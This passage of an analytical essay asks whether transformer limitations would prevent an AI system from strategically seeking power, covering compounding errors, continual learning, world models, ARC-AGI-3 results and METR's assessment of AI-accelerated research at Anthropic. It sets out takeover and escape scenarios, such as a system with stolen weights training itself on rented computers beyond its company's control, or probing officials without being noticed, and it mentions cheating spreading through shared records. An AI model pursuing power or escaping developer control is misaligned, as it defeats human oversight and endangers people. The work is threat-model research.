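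Repair can also fail because a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé tested models on a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces must change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They supplied the correct strategy and called the model separately for each move, showing it only the current position. The model o4-mini made hardly any errors on most moves, but it got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. A majority vote over many attempts does not help with such a move, because most of the votes are for the wrong answer.

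Pushkin and Abbé then let the model predict several moves ahead when its attempts disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This extended o4-mini's success from puzzles of 143 moves to 195. Different models tended to have trouble with different moves, so the obstacle was not a general limit of transformers. A team of different models might therefore do better than a team of copies of one model.

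The error rate may also change during a task. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* discusses a stronger version of the argument, in which each mistake takes the model further from its training text and so makes the next mistake more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a number for each word in a list and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Models that answered directly made more errors when earlier answers already contained some, and larger models were also affected. But models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These models still produced one token at a time, so fixing the problem did not require the redesign that LeCun had in mind.

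Sinha and colleagues also draw an optimistic conclusion from LeCun's formula. If a model has an error rate of e per step, its chance of success falls to 50% at a task length of ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps, or roughly 0.69/e. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore complete tasks about ten times as long, even if it never corrects any of them. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the length from 69 steps to 693, though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps.

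Real failures do not always follow the formula. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that no constant error rate per step fits both figures. To fit, the four-digit problem would need about six times as many steps, but long multiplication only goes from 9 single-digit products to 16. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes mistakes on such tasks to imprecise attention when a problem contains many similar tokens, rather than to a basic inability to compute the answer. If that is right, developers could reduce these errors without replacing the transformer.

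### Exact answers and good strategy

These theorems concern tasks with an exact answer, and most describe what happens as the input grows without limit. Strategic action seldom requires exact answers or unlimited inputs. Nobody can calculate the best way to win an election or a war, so people compare a few options, rely on experience and change the plan when it goes wrong. Most people would lose track of five cups after a few dozen quick swaps, though with a pencil they could follow 1,000. People with this weakness can still run governments, so the same weakness doesn't show that a transformer couldn't.

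To prove that transformers cannot act strategically, one would have to define success precisely and show that achieving it takes more computation than a transformer with a long chain of thought can perform. In principle, such a transformer can perform any polynomial-time computation, so success would have to require more than polynomial time. Perfect play in some games does require that when the board can be any size, but an AI system would only need to choose better than its human opponents, who cannot play perfectly either.

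The limit on a single pass could still matter in a fast contest. At 50 tokens per second, a model that needs 10,000 tokens to choose a response takes more than three minutes, which is too slow to respond to a missile or an automated trading system. The model would have to write a fast program in advance.

Compounding errors remain a serious problem where mistakes are permanent. A system that has to make 100 irreversible decisions, with a 1% chance of ruining the plan each time, would succeed only 37% of the time. This calculation depends on the number of irreversible decisions, so a system could write millions of tokens while considering each decision and still face only 100 such risks. The same calculation applies to a human conspirator, so the AI system would be at a disadvantage only if it ruined plans by mistake more often than people do, or had to make more irreversible decisions.

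The results about chains of thought do not show that training would produce a transformer that makes such decisions well. More reasoning steps also cannot supply facts a system lacks. A model could reason without error for a million tokens about whether a general will keep a promise and still be wrong because it knows too little about the general.

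## Do current models lack lasting learning or a model of the world?

A system that knows too little about a general could learn more by dealing with the general. If the general breaks a promise in March, the system should be warier in June and better at judging other generals. Some critics doubt that today's models can improve in this way, because using a model does not change its network. Others think that a model trained mainly on text never had an adequate picture of the world. These are probably the two strongest claims that current architectures lack something essential, and a Turing Award winner defends each.

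### Frozen weights and forgetting

A developer could update a deployed model's weights after every conversation, but the model would soon get worse at other things. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so the changes that teach it something new overwrite some of what it knew. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. An agent trained only on a month of talks with one government might get better at dealing with that government and worse at programming.

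The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier work with new ones. A researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* called replay the most successful method, but still thought neural networks mostly lacked the ability to learn over time, which the researcher considered a prerequisite for artificial general intelligence.

A network that keeps training can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to a new pair. The tasks stayed equally hard, so a drop in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Networks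 got up to 88% of the images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler design, and some did worse.

The same thing happened to a simulated robot shaped like an ant. Trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, it improved at walking for about 3 million steps and then began to fail. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although its surroundings hadn't changed. Most of the units in its network had become dormant.

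Dohare and colleagues fixed this with an algorithm called continual backpropagation. It trains the network in the normal way but also keeps a running score u of how much each unit contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and the w are the weights that carry that output to the next layer. Every so often, the algorithm replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it does not disturb what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units, this happens about once every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the researchers tested them.

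The paper concludes that lasting learning needs a random ingredient. Its results make this less certain, because an ordinary penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also preserved learning for at least 5,000 image tasks. The penalty worked less well for the ant. These networks were all small because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much. In one set of tests, larger networks lost less of their ability to learn, though they still lost some. Dohare and colleagues stress that the problem is not inherent in neural networks. Their work is therefore evidence against the usual training methods, but gives little support to the idea that only a new architecture could keep learning.

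### Sutton and Javed's big world

Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning and has since started a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, they set out their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs about it are approximations that it has to keep updating. On this view, a model that stops learning will fall behind, however much data it was trained on. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

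The hypothesis is especially plausible for strategic action. A system competing with several governments cannot contain a complete model of them, because each government includes thousands of people and probably AI systems as capable as the system itself. The governments also change their plans in response to what the system does.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a computer that also runs the agent's surroundings. The agent is therefore always limited, however large it grows, and they prove that it is equivalent to an agent that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states. In a synthetic test, deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes transformers, struggled to keep adapting.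 Deep linear networks did better, and improved as they got bigger, but they can only compute linear functions, so they could not replace a language model.

Sutton's proposed alternative is a design called Oak, for "options and knowledge". According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), all its components learn continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. The step size sets how far a single error moves a weight. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that standard methods attribute an error to all the weights, and so absorb a lot of noise. Suppose a system fails to predict that a minister will reject an offer on a rainy day after a bad poll. A standard method adjusts the weights for both the rain and the poll. Oak Lab's method would gradually learn to make large corrections for polls and tiny ones for rain.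 The lab's goal, which nobody has come close to achieving, is a trillion-parameter agent that learns in real time on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses.

The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that Sutton considers the lack of continual learning the main problem with today's systems. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". If he is right, current models lack something important, but a modest change to the way networks learn might supply it, which makes the gap less reassuring.

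The argument that an agent in a big world needs changing weights also has a gap. The agent has to keep changing, but it can update its notes while its weights stay fixed, so the argument depends on how well notes and other substitutes work.

### What developers use instead

The simplest substitute for lasting learning is a long context window. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in about 2 million tokens, which Transformer compares to 25 novels. An agent that produces 10 tokens per second would fill that window in 56 hours. Over three years it would produce about 950 million tokens, more than 470 times what the window holds, so it would have to leave out nearly all of them.

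Retrieval avoids this by keeping the whole record in a database and copying relevant passages into the window. But the agent has to know what to look for. Suppose a supplier kept postponing meetings shortly before going bankrupt. That experience might help the agent understand a general who keeps postponing meetings, but a search for records about generals would miss it. If the experience had changed the network's weights, the agent might recognize the pattern without a search.

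Developers can also add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, a method called low-rank adaptation. This takes little compute and leaves the model's original knowledge intact. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but would not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

Finally, the developer can train the next version of a model on records of what earlier copies did. Humans have no real equivalent. If one copy out of a million finds a good way to calm an angry minister, every copy of the next version could have that skill. Developers can continue training an existing model and mix in some older data, as a reader correctly pointed out in response to Transformer, which describes updating as retraining on everything the model already learned plus the new material. But the model still learns weeks or months after the event,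 and someone has to decide which outcomes were good enough to learn from. Pooled experience can also spread mistakes, much as cheating spread through the shared record in Vaid's experiments.

Some newer designs change the network itself. Google's Titans runs a small memory network beside a frozen model and updates the memory network's weights when something surprising happens. In Google's Nested Learning, some weights change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model of this type, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and its tests did not cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks the problem is a distraction, because scaling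 up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

### Chollet's test of learning

One way to find out whether the substitutes work is to put an agent in a situation it has never seen and measure how quickly it learns. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a series of tests around this idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with more training data. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his measure is

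(skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. By this standard, a person who plays chess well after 10,000 games is more intelligent than a program that needs 10 million games to reach the same level.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, uses coloured-grid puzzles. A solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Language models did badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, says the benchmark pinpointed when reasoning models arrived. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules harder to combine and interpret.

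Scores on the second test rose quickly too. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In December 2025, a startup called Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles by improving the prompts and code around GPT-5.2 (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*).

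ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, comes closer to testing strategic action because the solver has to act. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", whereas this one requires agents to adapt as they go. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but not the rules or the goal. It has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

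When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in a slightly different run, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI.

| Model | Keeps only the notes it writes | Keeps its reasoning between moves |
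|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | None reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns show results from different scaffolds. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other scaffold uses the developer's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. Switching from the standard scaffold to the developer's tools can raise the same network's score by 30 points or more. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so good memory made more difference than extra thinking in these games.

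The title of Constantin (2026) states its conclusion: *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Other results support the idea that harnesses matter enormously. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. Some of that gain came from giving the model a second attempt, with more reasoning, at any game where it scored below 80, and keeping the better result. But Constantin's title separates the harness from the model too sharply, since no harness can work out an unfamiliar game without a capable model inside it. To judge whether a system could act strategically, we need to look at how well the two work together.

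ARC Prize also made the scoring more lenient. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original standard, the second-best human player, gave luck too much weight. The standard is now the median player. Some of the rise in scores could reflect this change, but Astra's lead over the median is so large that it would probably have done well under the old standard too.

A system seeking power would benefit from needing few actions to learn, because trying ten approaches on ten officials to find out how a ministry works gives the ministry ten chances to notice. However, ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and closed-ended. One of them has guards and moving patrols, but they follow fixed rules and don't adapt to the player. A real security team would change its patrols once it saw a pattern in the intrusions. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early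 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas, but that still leaves out opponents who learn.

### Can good notes replace a change in the weights?

Transformer compares current models to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. He can look up a fact, but he never gets better at anything. The comparison suggests that an agent with frozen weights could never acquire a new skill, even with perfect notes.

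Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that an AI agent can learn at least some new skills without updating its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns during the games only through its context window and its own files. It tests each guess about the rules with a short burst of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available after the context window fills up. The agent started each game not knowing how to play and could often play well by the end. It scored 75.56% using an open model that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours, with no weights trained on the test games.

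A critic could reply that the agent learned only facts, since training had already given it a general skill at working out games and the notes just supplied the details of this one. The objection has some merit, but it applies to people too, since an experienced card player also relies on old skills to learn a new game. It is more useful to distinguish skills that people can write down from those they can't.

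If a skill can be written down completely, frozen weights don't in principle prevent a model from acquiring it. A transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, so it could follow one it reads in its notes. The model can also write software to perform the skill. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a library of tools for some games, including programs to find routes through a maze and predict the movements of patrols. Such programs would work just as well a year later, even if the model had no memory of writing them.

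Many human skills are harder to put into words. A perfect manual will not teach someone to ride a bicycle, and an experienced diplomat may be unable to explain how she knows that the other side is bluffing. An agent could store examples instead of rules, but it would have to reread them before each decision. With 500 negotiations of 4,000 tokens each, the examples would fill a window of 2 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, each reading would cost $20 without any discount for repeated text, which is trivial for a peace treaty but far too much for a text message. The agent might also overlook the example that mattered. Training on those 500 negotiations would cost more at first but could let the agent use the skill without rereading them.

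Nobody has settled how much this limits current agents, but a fairly simple experiment could help. Researchers could give an agent 200 similar tasks that it is initially bad at, such as negotiating with the same difficult customers, and tell it the outcome each time. One copy would keep notes, a second would be trained further on the same experience, and a group of people would do the tasks for comparison. If the first copy stopped improving long before the second, notes would be a poor substitute for training in that skill. Staff who do well at a company have usually had months to learn how it works, so weak learning on the job could be one reason the models Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work fell short.

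A short campaign would hardly need lasting learning. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to compromise the UK's hardest test network, and a session of that length could fit into a window of 2 million tokens at the pace assumed above. A strategy that takes years would need lasting learning more, because opponents learn throughout. But states have pursued strategies for decades while their officials retired and died, by relying on archives, manuals and training for new staff. An AI system could use equivalents of all three. New copies of the model would start with its trained skills, but they would know only what they had read about earlier work.

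Who controls the training may matter more than whether the network learns by itself. A system inside an AI company improves when the company trains it, so the company decides which experiences it learns from and can test each new version. A system that had stolen its own weights and rented computers could train itself on its own records. It would risk catastrophic forgetting but could keep the old weights as a backup. A network that learned continually would weaken the company's control even without a theft. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that if models keep learning after deployment, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

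### LeCun's case that text is not enough

LeCun objects to what language models learn in the first place. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them useful but a dead end. This objection is separate from his argument that their errors compound, which is about reliability. To plan, a system has to predict what its actions would cause. People rarely write down how objects fall, bend or block one another, because every reader already knows. A system that learns to predict text will therefore learn how people describe the world, but much less about how the world behaves.

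On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, based on about 16,000 waking hours and roughly 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerves. He put the text used to train a large language model at about 2 × 10^13 bytes, or 50 times less, though a person would need 170,000 years to read it.

Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful, because a system can only discover regularities in data that contain them. But people who are born blind miss nearly all of those 10^15 bytes and still learn to plan, run companies and hold high office. Many leading models now also learn from images and video. The four-year-old has learned very little about banking, treaties or military logistics, which libraries cover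 in great detail.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each drop when a glass of water falls. A JEPA first converts what it sees into a shorter, more abstract description, and predicts only the next description. If E is the network that makes the description, x is the scene now, a is an action and y is the scene afterwards, training reduces the error

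‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

where P is the predictor. The system could cheat by giving every scene the same description, which would make the error zero, so designers add something to prevent that. To plan, it tries out sequences of actions in P and picks one whose predicted result is close to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen.

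A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its design doesn't require it to predict the results of actions separately. But the two kinds of prediction overlap, because an agent's text includes its commands and their results. An agent that has to predict what a program will print after a change is predicting the effect of an action.

### World models inside language models, and beside them

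Experiments show that training a network to predict symbols can give it an internal model of the situation those symbols describe. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a separate small network to read the state of the board from the transformer's internal activity, which it did with high accuracy. When they altered that activity to represent a disc as the other colour, the transformer's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The transformer was therefore using an internal model of the board and had not just memorised common sequences.

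An AI system's world model can be much less sound than its predictions suggest. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The transformers' own directions were nearly always valid, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by those directions, it contained streets that could not exist. Closing 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues found a similar problem in a transformer that predicted planets' orbits well. After further training to predict forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law differed between samples.

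The taxi result is a serious concern for strategic action because a system could predict a ministry's behaviour almost perfectly in normal times, yet be badly wrong once its own actions ruled out some of the ministry's usual options. But the cause may be the training data more than the transformer. Transformers trained on random routes formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient routes, perhaps because they saw a greater variety of turns.

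General-purpose models made a comparable mistake on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays, describes a common failure labeled "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly noticed what an action did but still misunderstood the game. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

The agents that succeeded a few months later often built their models of the game outside the network. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another agent, Tycho, that can use a similar program and scored 100% on the public games for $2,986. Astra did some of this without being made to. It invented a compact notation in its notes for objects, rules and planned moves, and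 when it could run code, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against its observations.

This is a good answer to the claim that such systems cannot have a causal model of their surroundings. An explicit program can also be easier to correct than a pattern hidden in billions of weights, because a single failed prediction may show which rule is wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

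That doubt is reasonable. A short program can capture the few rules of a grid game exactly, but nobody could write a comparable program for a parliament, whose members have private motives and may change their votes because they have heard about the program.

### How much physics does a strategist need?

LeCun's argument is strongest for robots, but most ways of gaining power work through people and software. A system could hire people for physical work it could not do itself, just as an AI could pay someone to solve a Rubik's Cube.

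The system would still need some knowledge of the physical world, for example to recognize that a contractor's promise to build a power station in a month is unrealistic. Textbooks and engineering software contain much of that knowledge. Physical skill becomes essential only if people stop working for the system. Robots trained with something like a JEPA could then supply it, and the system commanding them could still be a language model.

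A poor model of people would be a much greater handicap. Anthropic's best models did little better than chance in METR's test of strategic judgment in early 2026, although they must have been trained on a great deal of text about companies and computer security. Text may be a worse guide to people's behavior than its volume suggests. Governments that impose curfews may have more riots than others because they impose them when they expect trouble, and a system that concluded that curfews cause riots would plan badly. Historians often explain such cases, so a model could learn the difference from their explanations. But there are almost no accounts of how officials, soldiers and rival AI systems respond when an AI system tries to take power from them. A system would have to learn that during the attempt, when a mistake could expose it.

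## Could AI research done by AI supply what is missing?

Even if critics are right about what the transformer lacks, AI systems may gain it sooner than those critics expect. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. If they get good enough at research, they could help find a design that retains what it learns from experience, or has whatever else turns out to be missing, years before human researchers would have found it alone. The transformer's limits would then hold AI back only for a while, and would be weak evidence of what AI can eventually do.

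This is the main argument against the claim that no quick redesign would supply a missing ability. It rests on three assumptions:

1. AI systems can do much of AI research before they have the missing ability.
2. A design with that ability exists, and researchers can find it at a cost some company can pay.
3. Research does not stall for lack of computing power or because experiments take too long.

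### Can a system research what it lacks?

The argument does not require fully automated research, as long as the part that AI cannot speed up is small. If research itself needs the missing ability, the argument looks circular, because an AI system that never gets better at its job might be unable to work out why. But people can supply what the system lacks. A scientist who has spent ten years on memory in neural networks can decide which ideas to test, and leave agents to write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.

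How small it is matters a great deal. Suppose that finding the new design would take human researchers 20 years at the old pace. A share h of that time cannot be shortened, either because only people can do the work or because the experiments take as long as they take. AI makes the rest s times as fast. The search then takes

20 × (h + (1 − h)/s) years.

| Share that cannot be shortened | Rest is 3 times as fast | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast |
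|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3 years | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 20% | 9.3 years | 5.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 13.3 years | 11 years | 10.1 years |

The 20 years are only for illustration, since nobody knows how hard the search would be. In the middle row, going from 10 times as fast to 100 times saves less than a year and a half, whereas reducing the fixed share from 50% to 20% at 10 times the speed saves more than five years.

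A suitable design probably exists. The human brain keeps learning for decades on about 20 watts, and continual backpropagation kept small networks learning for as long as Dohare and colleagues tested it. The cost of finding a design that works in a large model is much less certain. Google's HOPE was small, and good results at its size do not establish that the idea would work in a model several hundred times larger. Finding out would require paying for a test at that scale.

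### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

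The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

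This speed-up was not clear from publicly released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that those models were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.) In his view, including Anthropic's unreleased models rules out the single jump. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

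METR is more tentative about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, the remaining factors alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

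Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check that finding, which bears directly on whether experiments will hold research back. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

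METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one member of the team a job. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. The public evidence supports the speed-up fairly well but the 80% figure much less well, because METR cannot publish most of its reasons for that figure.

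### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met its doubling test for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version.

Anthropic's statements stop slightly short of this. In August, it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of that report was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American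 public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's figure is not conclusive. METR compared recent progress with the average rate over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above the average, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, but AECI mainly reflects tasks with clear answers.

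For the question of missing abilities, whether the factor is 1.8 or 2.1 matters much less than Cotra's estimate of how much faster methods have to improve to produce it. If computation and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, a year at double speed has to bring a combined 81-fold gain. If computation still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra puts the speed-up in methods at about 2.5 to 3 under reasonable assumptions, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of it.

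Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and the computing power available for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. If computing power stays the same, methods improve in proportion to the square root of the work, so improving them three times as fast takes nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten times as much, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra compares this to Anthropic's researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

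The tenfold figure depends on the assumption that researchers' work and experiments are equally important. If researchers' work has weight w and experiments have weight 1 − w, improving methods three times as fast takes 3^(1/w) times as much work from researchers. That is about 5 times as much if w is 0.7, and about 39 times if w is 0.3. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but METR has itself criticised surveys of this kind.

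Under the formula, extra thinking can also make up for any shortage of experiments, which cannot be true without limit. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that the time to an atomic bomb would not have halved if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, because they also needed uranium and plutonium. AI researchers similarly need chips. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes but the experiment takes two weeks to run, the company gains very little. A tenfold rise in research work that only doubles overall progress suggests that limits of this kind are already slowing AI research, even if they have not stopped it yet.

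### Better engineering or a new architecture

A company can greatly improve its models without changing their basic design. It can make the training software faster, clean up the data or write better automatic graders. In each case, somebody has already chosen a metric to improve, and agents can try thousands of variations. Inventing an architecture that retains what it learns might be different, because researchers may first have to realise that everyone has been improving the wrong metric.

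Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, drew this distinction in a panel discussion in September 2026. According to 张's Chinese account, *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), he contrasted automated research toward a measurable target with the "open-ended science" behind a change of paradigm, where nobody can specify the target in advance. His example is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill thinks that no optimisation process would have produced that choice, and that nobody knows whether AI could make a similar one. In the worst case he describes, development stalls because further progress requires a new technique that current AI cannot invent.

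The evidence from Anthropic mostly concerns engineering within a known design. AECI would also rise if AI invented a better architecture, so a rise in the index could reflect either. But METR judges that AI does not yet contribute highly significant advances by itself, which suggests that people still make the most important ones. Anthropic describes the same division in *When AI builds itself*. Its models match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remain much weaker at choosing goals. The company calls this the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

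Choosing which experiment to run is somewhere between carrying out instructions and choosing a goal, and it matters a lot when experiments are expensive. Suppose a company can afford 100 full-scale tests of new designs. If one in 500 plausible designs works, the company has an 18% chance of finding at least one that does. If better judgment about which designs to test raises the share of working designs among those tested to one in 50, the chance rises to 87%.

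The evidence on whether models have such judgment is mixed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agreed with experienced human researchers about which proposal they preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. However, the test rewards agreement with experts, so a model that correctly saw promise in an unfashionable proposal would lose points. For example, people choosing between game-playing and next-token prediction in 2016 might not have agreed with Radford.

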